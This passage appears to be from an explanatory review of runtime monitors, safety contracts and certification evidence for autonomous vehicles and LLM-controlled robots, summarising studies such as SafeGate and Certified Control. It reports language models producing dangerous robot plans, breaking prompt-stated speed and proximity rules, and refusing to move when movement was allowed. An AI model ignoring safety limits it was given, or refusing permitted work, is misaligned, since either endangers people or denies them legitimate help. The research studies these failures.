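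Prebet and colleagues tried this on a second network, which they had trained with more emergency braking. It had no crashes in 1,000 test drives, but the search found 11,059 regions of states with unsafe commands. Simulations that started there produced 8,713 crashes when the car ahead braked hard. In 40 of these cases, even full braking led to a crash, which the researchers traced to the simulator's coarse time steps, but the network caused the rest.

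### Plans that succeed and are still dangerous

A language model usually works at a higher level, turning an instruction in words into a list of actions that other programs carry out. Those actions can follow the instruction exactly and still be unsafe.

In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that must put down a knife with a child nearby. Putting the knife on the table or in a drawer would achieve the goal, but only the drawer is safe, because the child can reach the table.

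Zhang and colleagues built 12,279 tasks of this kind and wrote down for each one when an action is dangerous, such as placing a knife on a table that has a child near it. A checking program used these conditions, but the language models did not see them. On the 1,044 hardest tasks, the best planner, Gemini 3 Pro, failed to produce a workable plan only 0.4% of the time, but over 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 was the safest of the 23 models, but nearly one in five of its workable plans was dangerous. Among 18 open models, the share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the share that avoided danger stayed between 38% and 57%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

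An obvious remedy is to include the safety rules in the model's instructions. Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, gave language models five rules for a humanoid robot. The robot had to

- stop if its camera disconnected;
- move at no more than 30% of full speed with a person closer than 1 m;
- stay still with a person closer than 0.5 m;
- sit down when its battery fell below 15%;
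- remain inside its workspace.

The models then received 100 commands per session, with simulated sensor readings. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely or never broke the rules, but GPT-4o-mini broke them up to 13 times in a session. With a shorter conversation history, GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 3.8 violations to 7.2, although it made other mistakes less often. Models also made the opposite error, refusing to move when slow movement was allowed.

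A few lines of ordinary code could enforce all five rules regardless of the model or the length of the conversation. Bajrami and colleagues agree and used the rules mainly as a baseline. A model that can't reliably follow a numerical limit is a poor choice for following rules that need judgement.

### Task safety contracts

In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) move the rules outside the planner. Their system, SafeGate, starts before any plan exists. A language model lists the hazards of a command, based first on the task alone, then on the surroundings, and then on the person the robot is serving. It must also list missing information, such as that person's age. SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template that people wrote in advance, drawing on ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots.

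SafeGate then applies fixed rules to the command. It rejects commands such as throwing a knife at someone, which involve a severe hazard that nothing can prevent. If important information is missing, SafeGate asks the user for it. If a hazard has no template, the command has to wait until someone writes one. Otherwise, SafeGate authorises the command and combines the clauses of the matching templates into a task safety contract.

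For the command "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", a contract might contain clauses like these:

| Clause | Meaning | When the monitor checks it | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | Must hold before a certain kind of action | Before that action | The lid is closed before the robot lifts the cup |
| Invariant | Must hold in every state | After every action | The cup is upright |
| Abort condition | A danger that must never occur | Before and after every action | The cup is leaking |

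A guard works like a precondition in Meyer's Eiffel. The planner receives the contract along with the command and writes a list of actions. Before the robot moves, SafeGate works through the list symbolically, tracking facts such as what the robot is holding and which doors are open. At each step, it checks the contract's clauses with the logic solver Z3. If the planner can't repair a faulty plan within a set number of attempts, SafeGate rejects the command.

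The monitor checks the clauses again during execution, this time against the observed scene. After any violation, it halts the robot and refuses all further actions, so the planner cannot override the halt. SOTER, an earlier system that *ADF-EA* (2026) compares with SafeGate, instead switches to a safe controller. A permanent halt is simpler and harder to bypass, but it may leave the robot holding a leaking cup over a child.

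The monitor also checks only between actions. If carrying the cup across the room is a single ten-second action and a child runs into the robot's path after two seconds, the monitor won't check again for another eight, so the robot needs a faster monitor for collisions.

### How well did SafeGate work?

Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate's decisions to accept or refuse 230 benchmark commands. They compared SafeGate with two language models given safety instructions and with SELP and RoboGuard, earlier systems that check commands against logical constraints.

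| System | Safe commands accepted (of 83) | Unsafe commands accepted (of 100) | Ambiguous commands referred to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 | 0 | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 0 | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 71.7% |
| SELP | 71 | 26 | Not possible |
| RoboGuard | 62 | 39 | Not possible |

SafeGate was the only system that accepted more than 90% of the safe commands and no unsafe ones. But the right response to an ambiguous command was to ask for clarification, and SafeGate did this far less often than either language model. Obi and colleagues say it could resolve some of these commands without asking, but they do not report how often it did so correctly.

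Even if the 100 commands were a random sample of what real users ask for, zero errors would show with 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below about 3%. In a further test, SafeGate blocked all 30 dangerous tasks in a household simulator, but a system that refused every task would have scored just as well.

None of these rates cover the monitor. Obi and colleagues tested the contracts, the plan check and the monitor on a real robot, but they describe the results only in words. The fixed decision rules also depend on the language model's list of hazards. If the list omits a hazard, SafeGate has nothing to match to a template, and it authorises the command by default.

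### A contract calculated from the rest of the robot

SafeGate builds its contracts from a list of known hazards. For a single part of a robot, engineers can instead calculate the contract from what the whole system must achieve and what the other parts need. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) did this for a simulated warehouse robot in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* and gave the contract to a language model as its design task.

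The robot had 90 seconds to drive 12 m and stop at a dock, without exceeding 0.5 m/s or coming within 0.40 m of a worker who crossed its path. All its parts were fixed except the controller that sets its speed and turning rate. Each fixed part had its own contract. For example, the perception software's contract guaranteed that it would overstate the distance to a person by at most 0.30 m, but only if the robot turned no faster than 0.8 radians per second while a person was in view. In a faster turn, the camera image and the laser scan no longer line up.

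Let (A, G) be the contract of the whole system and (A′, G′) the combined contract of the fixed parts, with each letter standing for a set of runs as before. The contract for the missing part is called the quotient:

assumption: A ∩ G′
guarantee: G ∩ A′, whenever the assumption holds

The controller may rely on the system's assumptions about its environment and on the other parts meeting their guarantees. It must achieve the system's goal and keep the other parts' assumptions true. An engineer who writes the task by hand can easily forget the second requirement. The quotient is also the least restrictive sufficient contract, so it doesn't rule out any design unnecessarily.

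The quotient limits the true distance to the worker, but the controller receives only a reported distance, which may be 0.40 seconds old. Damera and colleagues therefore added a margin. The calculation below uses a speed of 0.5 m/s and 0.05 seconds until the next control step.

| Part of the margin | Distance |
|---|---|
| Required clearance | 0.40 m |
| Error in the reported distance | 0.30 m |
| Tolerances for both movements | 0.04 m |
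| The robot's movement in 0.45 seconds | 0.225 m |
| The worker's movement in 0.45 seconds, at up to 1.5 m/s | 0.675 m |
| Smallest reported distance allowed | 1.64 m |

The language model, which had 27 billion parameters, first tried to write a whole controller and then a smaller program to correct the commands of an existing one. None of these attempts passed the tests, whatever instructions it had. It then chose from a menu of 384 ready-made correcting programs, so the results below show how well it selected a design, not how well it wrote one. (It did later write part of the perception software successfully under a derived contract.)

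### What happened when the worker crossed

Damera and colleagues compared the derived contract with a formal contract that stated only the system's goal and assumed the other parts were perfect. The derived contract allowed 12 of the 384 designs, all of them safe even with the other parts at the limits of their contracts. The goal-only contract allowed 112, of which 88 were unsafe at those limits. The derived contract's added margin also ruled out at least 12 safe designs.

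A third version of the task described the goal, the other parts' limits and the turning rates they needed in plain language.

| Instructions to the model | Chosen design safe at the other parts' limits | Safe runs, ordinary tests | Safe runs, difficult setting | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived contract | Yes | 30 of 30 | 4 of 4 | 1.42 m |
| Goal only, first choice | Yes | 30 of 30 | Not run | 1.57 m |
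| Goal only, later choice | No | 30 of 30 | 16 of 22 | 0.14 m |
| Plain language | Yes | 30 of 30 | Not run | 1.22 m |

The model's first choice under the goal-only contract happened to be safe. The researchers asked for 20 more, of which three were unsafe, and tested one of the unsafe ones, which passed every ordinary test. They then searched for conditions in which the other parts worked at their limits but still met their contracts. Under those conditions, the robot kept driving into the worker's path and came within 0.14 m of the worker. The rate of 6 failures in 22 runs applies only to this setting and does not estimate how often the design would fail in a normal warehouse.

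A different failure occurred when a test controller broke another component's assumption by turning at 1.2 radians per second before docking, which was too fast for the positioning software. In all nine simulated runs, the robot reported that it had docked while it was still 0.26 m away. The controller passed all the goal-only tests, but the derived contract rejected it.

The study supports including the other parts' needs in the task more strongly than it supports using formal contracts instead of plain language. The plain-language task contained the same facts, and the chosen design was just as safe in ordinary tests, although it failed the stricter derived contract in 9 of 30 runs, on the docking tolerance and the safety margin. Calculating the contract has a clearer advantage when a part changes. When the researchers allowed perception reports to be 0.80 seconds old instead of 0.40, the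 derived contract admitted none of the 288 simpler designs on the menu, while the goal-only contract still admitted 120.

### Harms that the contract leaves out

These studies support the idea that a monitor can limit harm without information about how the controller works, because the contract has to specify only the harm and not its cause. Prebet's monitor prevented crashes by a network whose training had rarely included hard braking, and it would apply the same limit to a network with a programming error or corrupted memory.

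Monitoring can miss a harm that the contract does not mention. A monitor that checks only for collisions would let the robot leave the knife beside the child. Zhang's checking program catches this plan easily, but only because someone had written down that danger. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey (2026) separates whether a robot's actions had the intended effects from whether it understood the request. A robot that misunderstands a request can bring the wrong medicine while keeping to every limit on speed and distance.

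Longer lists of rules help only if they are translated accurately into monitors. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to turn written laboratory rules into monitors, such as one that stops a robot from pouring hydrochloric acid into a container of bleach. In simulated laboratory tasks, the rate of unsafe events was 39.5% when a model without this training translated the rules and 23.8% with the best version of their system. Monitors were running in both cases, so the difference reflects better translation. On rules from unfamiliar sources, the best version's conditions exactly matched those written by human annotators only 23.1% of the time.

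A monitor can check a correct rule only if it has the right measurements. The acid monitor needs the container's current contents as input. A simulator can supply this, but a camera may not distinguish bleach from water. Bajrami and colleagues give "do not hand the tool blade-first" as an example of a rule that no measured quantity captures directly. A learned classifier could supply the missing fact, but the contract would then depend on the classifier being correct.

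Cofer lists monitors that watch a network's inputs or internal activity instead of its outputs, and these are a partial exception. A machine could slow down whenever its camera images look unlike the training data, even if nobody has named the danger. This would help with fog or an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, but probably not with the knife, because a kitchen with a knife, a table and a child in it is an ordinary scene.

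## How can the monitor or the contract itself be wrong?

Suppose a quarry hauler has an accident even though it has a monitor meant to stop it before it hits anything. The cause could be any of four failures.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The sensors mislead the monitor | Dust hides a rock from the laser scanner |
| The monitor is badly built | The program treats a missing distance reading as a clear road |
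| The contract omits a hazard | The edge of the road gives way, and no clause mentions soft ground |
| Monitor and controller fail for the same reason | Low sun blinds the one camera that both of them use |

Proving the monitor's code correct helps only with the missing reading.

### Why a simple monitor has trouble seeing

Monitors traditionally check a machine's decisions but assume its estimate of the surroundings is correct, according to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024). If the perception software wrongly reports an empty road, such a monitor will let the car drive on. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) surveyed fatal crashes involving automated driving. In all four that had a public investigation report, the system had either not detected an obstacle or ignored it. One obstacle was a pedestrian that the system kept reclassifying.

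A monitor could have its own, simpler perception instead. In their paper on Certified Control, Jackson and colleagues argue that this is not enough for cars, because a monitor needs three properties:

- It is verifiable if engineers can prove it correct or test it exhaustively.
- It is sensitive if it prevents collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions.
- It is tolerant if it intervenes only when the car is really at risk.

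A monitor can combine any two of verifiability, sensitivity and tolerance. A monitor that never lets the car move is verifiable and sensitive, and one that never intervenes is verifiable and tolerant. A monitor that uses the car's full perception system, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does, can be sensitive and tolerant, but nobody can verify it.

Snow shows why all three are hard to combine. A lidar measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and snowflakes reflect pulses too. Suppose a simple monitor brakes when more than 5% of the reflections come from within the stopping distance. It would miss a motorcycle that produces 4%, but stop the car on an empty road in a snow shower that produces 8%. Lowering the limit to 3% would catch the motorcycle but also stop the car in lighter snow. A program that recognises snowflakes would help, but engineers would have to verify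 it too.

This is an argument about current technology, not a theorem, and it depends on how much sensitivity a car needs. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, analysed an older lidar algorithm that contains no neural network. It finds obstacles from their geometry without identifying them, since a car can avoid an object without knowing what it is. They derived bounds on what the algorithm always detects. In simplified form, an obstacle of height y at distance x is certain to be detected if

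y ≥ a·x + b

where a and b depend on the lidar. Suppose a is 1 cm per metre and b is 5 cm. The car then detects a 30 cm obstacle from 25 m away. If it needs half a second to respond and brakes at 5 m/s², it can safely drive at about 13.5 m/s (49 km/h). For a 10 cm obstacle, the distance falls to 5 m and the safe speed to 5 m/s (18 km/h).

*Perception Simplex* uses a geometric detector to check a neural network's detections and makes the car respond if the network has missed an obstacle in the car's path. The detector is verifiable, but the known limits on its sensitivity hold only under stated conditions. The detector also has to either filter out snow or brake for it.

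### Making the controller supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues propose dividing the work differently, by requiring the main controller to send the monitor a certificate with each proposed action. The controller can be as complex as its designers like. The certificate contains sensor readings that show the action is safe, and the monitor only has to check them, which is much easier than finding them. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can select readings but can't invent any.

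To drive on through snow, the controller removes the reflections that it attributes to snowflakes and sends a selection of the rest. Each remaining lidar point is evidence of a clear line from the sensor to the point of reflection. The monitor makes three checks:

1. No point is closer than the stopping distance.
2. The points extend across the whole width and height of the lane ahead.
3. The gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set size.

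Suppose the largest permitted gaps are 10 cm horizontally and 20 cm vertically. If an obstacle 15 cm wide and 30 cm tall stood within the stopping distance, at least one point would lie on it, and the first check would fail. If the controller mistook the obstacle for snow and left out its points, the third check would fail because the gap would be too large. An error in the snow filter can therefore stop the car needlessly but can't hide an obstacle of this size.

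The team tested this on a model car at one-tenth scale. They dropped confetti in front of it as snow, and the monitor correctly accepted certificates when the way was clear. They then hung plastic cables in its path as fallen branches and altered the controller to filter them out. The monitor rejected the certificate. (In describing these tests, the paper swaps its own terms "sensitivity" and "tolerance".)

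The monitor had 32 lines of code, while the controller had 2,162, most of them in software libraries. The team proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used the solver Z3 to check the geometric argument for rows of up to about 100 points. This is good evidence that the monitor is verifiable. The evidence on the other two properties is weaker because the paper reports demonstrations but no error rates.

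Even with a certificate, a pole 5 cm wide could stand undetected between the points, and the monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. Avoiding needless stops now depends on the controller, because a bug that produces a bad certificate will stop the car on a clear road. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem where stopping is risky. The monitor also still depends on trustworthy sensor readings. The model car did not sign its lidar readings, although a separate timing test showed that signing and checking 100 points could take as little as 1.4 milliseconds.

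Lane markings are harder to certify because a pixel doesn't prove anything about distance. Some cars have steered towards concrete barriers, apparently because sunlight on the concrete looked like a lane line. Jackson and colleagues reproduced this with tape on a raised platform, which looked like an ordinary lane line to the camera. Their monitor rejected the tape because lidar points along it were not at ground level. However, the monitor had to trust the controller's calculation of where the ground was, because the controller supplied no evidence for it.

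### Monitors that work from images

Some conditions, such as "the gripper is holding the cup", are difficult to express as distances or speeds. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) let engineers specify such a condition with a reference picture. A neural network called an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar scenes tend to get similar embeddings. The monitor treats the condition as true when the distance between the current embedding and the reference picture's embedding is below a threshold. Engineers can then combine such conditions into rules with the usual temporal operators.

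In one example, the rule is that the gripper never grasps an object. The reference pictures show an ungrasped object, and the threshold is 0.409. The distances in four successive images are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The last exceeds the threshold, so the monitor reports a violation, and the gripper has indeed just grasped the object.

The threshold determines which errors the monitor makes. One way to choose it is to maximise the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that the monitor detects). The other is conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses recorded runs with known answers:

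1. In each run, find the images in which the condition really holds.
2. Note the largest distance among them, which belongs to the hardest case to detect.
3. Sort these values over all runs and choose one high in the list as the threshold. With 40 runs and a permitted failure rate of 10%, it is the 37th smallest.

In at least 90% of new runs, the monitor detects the condition in every image where it holds. This guarantee requires the new runs to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that they come from the same circumstances and their order does not matter. A different camera or building could invalidate it.

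| Test | Result with the F1 threshold | Result with the conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car reaches a goal | Precision 0.87, recall 0.83 | Precision 0.79, recall 0.93 |
| Simulated robot arm grasps an object | Precision 0.97, recall 0.999 | Precision 0.98, recall 0.88 |
| Simulated robot arm places an object | Precision 0.90, recall 1.00 | Precision 0.93, recall 0.92 |

The conformal threshold raised recall for the car, as intended, but lowered it for the arm. Recall fell for the arm because the F1 threshold already detected almost every true case, while the conformal method permits misses in one run out of ten.

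On five recordings of real robot arms, the method had an average F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.39 for Qwen2-VL, a small vision-language model from 2024. The method identified the right order of steps in four of the five recordings. This is a small sample, and a newer model would be a stronger baseline.

The guarantee also covers only one kind of error in one condition. For the rule "never go near a fire", an engineer wants high recall, because the monitor must recognise every image that shows the robot near one. But for "keep holding the cup", a looser threshold makes the monitor more likely to treat the cup as held after the robot has dropped it.

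### Error bounds that work for many rules

In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) set out to build a monitor that engineers could reuse when the rules change. Their network uses images to estimate the margins by which basic conditions hold, such as the clearance in front. A short calculation then combines these margins into the robustness of whichever rule the engineer chooses.

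This calculation only picks out smallest and largest values, so it never increases the largest error. If every estimated margin is too high by at most 0.8, the result for any combination is also too high by at most 0.8. One round of conformal calibration can therefore cover a whole family of rules. The monitor subtracts the error bound from its estimate and reports "safe" if the result is positive and "uncertain" otherwise. With a bound of 0.8, it reports an estimated margin of 2 as safe and one of 0.5 as uncertain.

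One version estimates the seven current margins and stores them. The other directly estimates 70 values that summarise stretches of time, such as the smallest front clearance during the last 16 steps. In a simulated crossing with three pedestrians, the first version had a slightly tighter bound over the shortest stretch (0.21 compared with 0.33), but the second was four times tighter over 16 steps (0.56 compared with 2.25).

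The tests also used 567 scenarios from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, each 8.8 seconds long. The monitors received small overhead pictures drawn from the recorded positions rather than camera images, so their input had no glare, rain or dirt on a lens.

The weaker form of the guarantee is that the bound holds with 90% probability at a randomly chosen moment of a drive, and the stronger form is that it holds throughout the drive with the same probability. The table shows how much less often the monitor reported "safe" under the stronger guarantee, for the rule "enough front clearance during the last 0.4 seconds". The rule was true at every moment of the test, so an ideal monitor would have reported "safe" 100% of the time.

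| Version | Bound, random moment | Reported safe | Bound, whole drive | Reported safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates current margins | 1.64 | 91.0% | 4.27 | 75.4% |
| Estimates summaries over time | 0.82 | 96.9% | 6.36 | 64.1% |

A machine that slowed down whenever its monitor was uncertain would therefore slow down needlessly for a quarter to a third of the time under the stronger guarantee.

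The weaker guarantee has a more serious problem, because it can hold even when the monitor misses many violations. One other condition was true 96% of the time, and the version that estimates summaries reported "safe" at 31.9% of the moments when it was false. The guarantee still held because these errors made up only about 1.3% of all moments. A 90% guarantee over a whole drive gives little information about the rare moments that matter most, so engineers should measure errors on dangerous cases separately. Both guarantees again require exchangeable drives. The method assumes this and can't establish it, just as ModelPlex assumes a bound on physical deviation.

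### How often will a good monitor brake for nothing?

Suppose a monitor makes ten checks a second and gives one false alarm per million checks. A million checks take 100,000 seconds, so the vehicle would intervene needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have about 360 needless interventions a day. If the response is hard braking, some will happen with another vehicle close behind.

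The car could wait for two alarms in a row before braking, but this would delay its response to every real danger by a tenth of a second. The reduction in needless braking depends on whether the errors are independent. If they were, the car would brake needlessly only once in about 3,000 years. But a reflection that misleads a sensor will probably still be there a tenth of a second later, and if half of the false alarms are followed by another, the car still brakes needlessly about every 56 hours.

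Changing the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms also increases missed detections. Suppose a gap of 10 m is dangerous and one of 11 m is harmless, and the sensor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The last column assumes that the car always keeps a gap of 11 m.

| Monitor brakes below | Dangerous readings missed | Time between needless interventions |
|---|---|---|
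| 10.0 m | 50% | 97 hours |
| 10.2 m | 16% | 53 minutes |
| 10.4 m | 2.3% | 74 seconds |
| 10.6 m | 0.1% | 4 seconds |

No threshold in the table is good enough. If the sensor had half the error, a monitor with a threshold of 10.5 m would miss about one dangerous reading in 3.5 million and intervene needlessly about every 97 hours.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for this trade-off. Safety gain is the improvement in safety from adding the monitor, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost to its interventions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applied them to a network that helps aircraft land using camera images. One monitor checked whether the aircraft was within its operational design domain, and another rejected images unlike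 the training data. Together they reduced the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.127, at an availability cost of 0.275. The second monitor rejected most corrupted images, but it also rejected many images that the network could have handled, such as some in fog.

### Checks that let the wrong values through

Even a simple rule such as a speed limit is easy to program badly. A team at Carnegie Mellon University tested more than 25 autonomous systems over ten years by sending them altered messages. Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues report in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* that several systems broke their speed limits after receiving a negative speed command or the value NaN ("not a number"), which computers use for results such as zero divided by zero.

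Suppose the limit is 2 m/s and the program rejects a command if "speed > 2" is true. The command −5 passes, and the robot reverses at 5 m/s. NaN also passes, because that comparison is false for NaN. A safer program accepts a command only if "−2 ≤ speed ≤ 2" is true, which rejects both −5 and NaN.

Another common error is to check each direction separately. A drone that flies forwards at 1.5 m/s and sideways at 1.5 m/s is within the limit in both directions, but its actual speed is about 2.1 m/s. The team found this error in the drone software ArduPilot during normal operation, without altering any messages.

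Tools that derive the program from a proof, such as VeriPhy, prevent many such mistakes, but they can't help if nobody has written the rule. Most of the systems the team tested had no safety specification precise enough to test against. One exception was a driverless ground vehicle, in which the testers found 22 of the 27 bugs only because they checked safety rules as well as looking for software crashes. In another robot, testers found that the arm could hit the robot's own body. The developers did not fix the problem, and it later happened in use and damaged the gripping tool beyond repair.

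### When monitor and controller fail together

A monitor can miss the controller's errors if the two share a sensor, a map or training data, because the same fault can mislead both. Similarly, three computers that run the same program and vote on the result can outvote a broken chip but not a programming error, because all three have it. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, therefore requires sufficient independence between monitor and controller. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains that engineers must find and remove both common causes of failure and failures that spread from one part to the other. Certified Control is exposed to shared faults because its monitor uses readings from the controller's sensors. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving the monitor an additional sensor.

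Using separate sensors doesn't make the monitor and controller fully independent. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, studied a simulated car with a neural network as its controller and a monitor that used a lidar the network did not. They measured the monitor's coverage, the share of crashes it prevents out of those the controller would otherwise cause. They recorded each drive until the car crashed, then replayed it and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds. Coverage sometimes fell as the network received more training.

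| | Before more training | After more training |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations that the monitor can handle | 90 | 15 |
| Dangerous situations that it can't handle | 10 | 15 |
| Coverage | 90% | 50% |
| Crashes | 10 | 15 |

The retrained controller alone gets into 30 dangerous situations instead of 100, but the car crashes more often. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that this can happen and that a manufacturer can't simply reuse an old coverage figure after retraining the controller.

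A monitor's measured success rate applies only to the mix of situations in the test, and a new controller changes that mix. The Simplex architecture lets engineers replace the controller without verifying the monitor again because it relies on a proof instead of a measured rate.

### Deciding what to monitor, and where

To find missing clauses, engineers need a systematic way to look for hazards. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control. It can therefore find dangers that arise when every component works correctly but the components interact badly, as *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains. *RL-STPA* (2026) divides the method into five steps, which Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, had already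 used to design monitors for an automatic emergency braking system:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as injuries, and the hazards that lead to them, such as too small a gap to the object ahead.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who sends commands and feedback to whom. Here a braking controller brakes the car and sends a status signal, and a separate speed controller should release the throttle when it receives that signal.
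3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. The braking command could be missing, unnecessary, late or too short.
4. Work out why this might happen, for example because of a wrong sensor reading, a faulty algorithm or a delayed message.
5. Turn the answers into requirements. Each cause also suggests a place for a monitor.

The third step treats unnecessary braking as a hazard as well, so the analysis covers false alarms from the start.

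Gautham and colleagues then injected faults into a simulation of the system. In the first test, the braking controller applied the brakes but did not update its status signal. The speed controller therefore kept the throttle open, and the car braked and accelerated at the same time. After 4 seconds the gap was 1.9 m, below the safe minimum of 2.4 m.

| Monitor | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At the speed controller | If the status signal reports braking, the throttle is released | No alarm, because the signal reported no braking |
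| On the network | Messages arrive on time | No alarm, because they did |
| At the braking controller | If the car is braking hard, the status signal reports braking | Alarm well before the gap became unsafe |

The speed controller followed its own rule, so only a monitor at the source of the false signal could detect the fault.

In the second test, an attacker flooded the car's internal network with messages, delaying the data about the object ahead. The network monitor raised the first alarm. The monitor at the braking controller detected the problem much later, when the car should already have been slowing down but was not. Detecting a problem close to its cause leaves more time to respond, but a monitor further along can catch problems that others miss.

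Both faults came from the list the researchers had produced with STPA, so the experiment supports their choice of where to place the monitors but does not test whether the list was complete. In a stronger test, a separate team would choose the faults without seeing the analysis.

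## How far does a record of compliance justify trust?

A quarry worker who has seen a hauler stop for people a hundred times will probably come to trust it. That trust is warranted only if the hauler is likely to behave safely in the situations it will meet next. People overtrust a machine when their confidence exceeds its reliability, and then they watch it too little or stand too close. They can also undertrust a machine that is more reliable than they think, like pilots who switch off a collision avoidance system that would have saved them.

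Compliance evidence consists of proofs, monitor verdicts and logs. Accident figures measure something else, and each kind of evidence leaves a different gap.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A proof about a model | Every run of the model keeps the property | Whether the machine and its surroundings match the model |
| A monitor verdict on one run | The recorded trace kept or broke the property | All other runs, and anything the sensors missed |
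| A long record without violations | Violations are rare in conditions like those in the record | New conditions, new software and harms outside the contract |
| Accident outcomes | How often people came to harm | The causes, and disasters too rare to have happened yet |

A clean record of compliance does not cover situations that no machine has met, whereas a proof, such as those behind ModelPlex, can. It also does not reveal hazards that nobody wrote into the contract, though accident figures can.

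### What 100,000 clean hours support

Suppose a fleet of haulers has worked for 100,000 hours and its monitors have found no violation. If violations occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of a clean record over T hours is e^(−λT). To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this probability to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/T

If a system runs for 100,000 hours without a violation, the record supports, with 95% confidence, a rate below 3 violations per 100,000 hours, or one in about 33,000 hours. At any higher rate, a violation-free record of that length would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

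A rate of 3 violations per 100,000 hours may be less reassuring than it sounds. A fleet of 100 haulers, each working 20 hours a day, reaches 100,000 operating hours in 50 days, so that rate would mean about 22 violations a year.

A clean record alone cannot practically show that a failure is very rare. Fisher, Collins and colleagues note in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that aviation typically requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Supporting that figure this way would take 3 billion hours, or more than 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. Engineers therefore have to support such claims mainly with proofs and analysis of the design.

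The calculation also makes several assumptions that real records often break.

| What is different | Highest rate that the record supports |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 per 100,000 hours |
| The fleet had one violation | 4.7 per 100,000 hours |
| The monitor detects only half of all violations | 6 per 100,000 hours |
| The contract's assumption held for only 40,000 of the hours | 7.5 per 100,000 hours in which the assumption holds |
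| The question is about wet gravel, which made up 1% of the hours | 300 per 100,000 hours on wet gravel |

The fourth row matters because a run counts as compliant whenever the assumption fails, whatever the machine does. An operator could therefore lengthen a record of compliance by running the machine in conditions that the contract excludes.

The last row shows what happens when conditions change. The fleet has spent only 1,000 hours on wet gravel, so the record can't rule out a rate of 3 violations per 1,000 such hours. If the haulers move to a site where the gravel is wet a third of the time, they could have one violation every 1,000 hours, about 33 times the rate that the original record seemed to support.

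The hours must also be independent. A hundred haulers that drive the same loop with the same software may repeat a few situations thousands of times. After a software update, the record starts again at zero unless engineers can show that the change doesn't affect the property. The operator should fix the counting period in advance, because anyone who restarts the count after each violation will eventually have a long period without one.

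### Counting crashes instead of violations

Waymo's comparison with human drivers measures outcomes. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This is stronger evidence of safety than a compliance record of the same length, because it doesn't depend on anyone having written the right contract. An injury counts whether its cause was a braking error, a misread sign or something nobody had thought of. But Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. The result is also an average over years in which Waymo kept changing its software.

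The comparison is much weaker for deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on US roads, so 270 million miles of average human driving would lead to about three deaths. A difference between three deaths and one or two could easily be due to chance.

Crash figures also omit dangerous behaviour that doesn't lead to a crash. When Waymo's cars entered a closed stretch of freeway in November 2026, there were no collisions, by the company's account, so the episode would not worsen its crash rate. A monitor with a rule about closures would have recorded every entry. Conversely, under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car can hit a pedestrian who stepped out too late without breaking its contract. A regulator who sees only crash figures or only compliance records will miss some failures.

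### Joining the evidence in a safety case

*Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) describes certification as a judgement that deploying a system in a given context will not pose unacceptable risks. The judgement rests on claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. Traditional software standards mostly prescribe the evidence and leave the claims and argument implicit. Aircraft software, for example, needs a demanding form of code testing called MC/DC, but it isn't clear whether this is meant to show that the testing was adequate, that the requirements were good or that the code has no unintended functions. A safety case states all three elements explicitly so that an authority or other outside reviewer can examine them. Safety cases began in Britain after several disasters in the petrochemical industry.

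For the quarry hauler, the argument that it will not run anyone over might have four steps:

1. In the model, the hauler always stops before it reaches a person. The evidence is a proof.
2. The real hauler and quarry match the model, or a monitor detects the mismatch in time. The evidence is brake tests, sensor tests and monitor logs.
3. After an alarm, the fallback controller stops the hauler safely. The evidence is a proof about the fallback and tests with deliberate faults.
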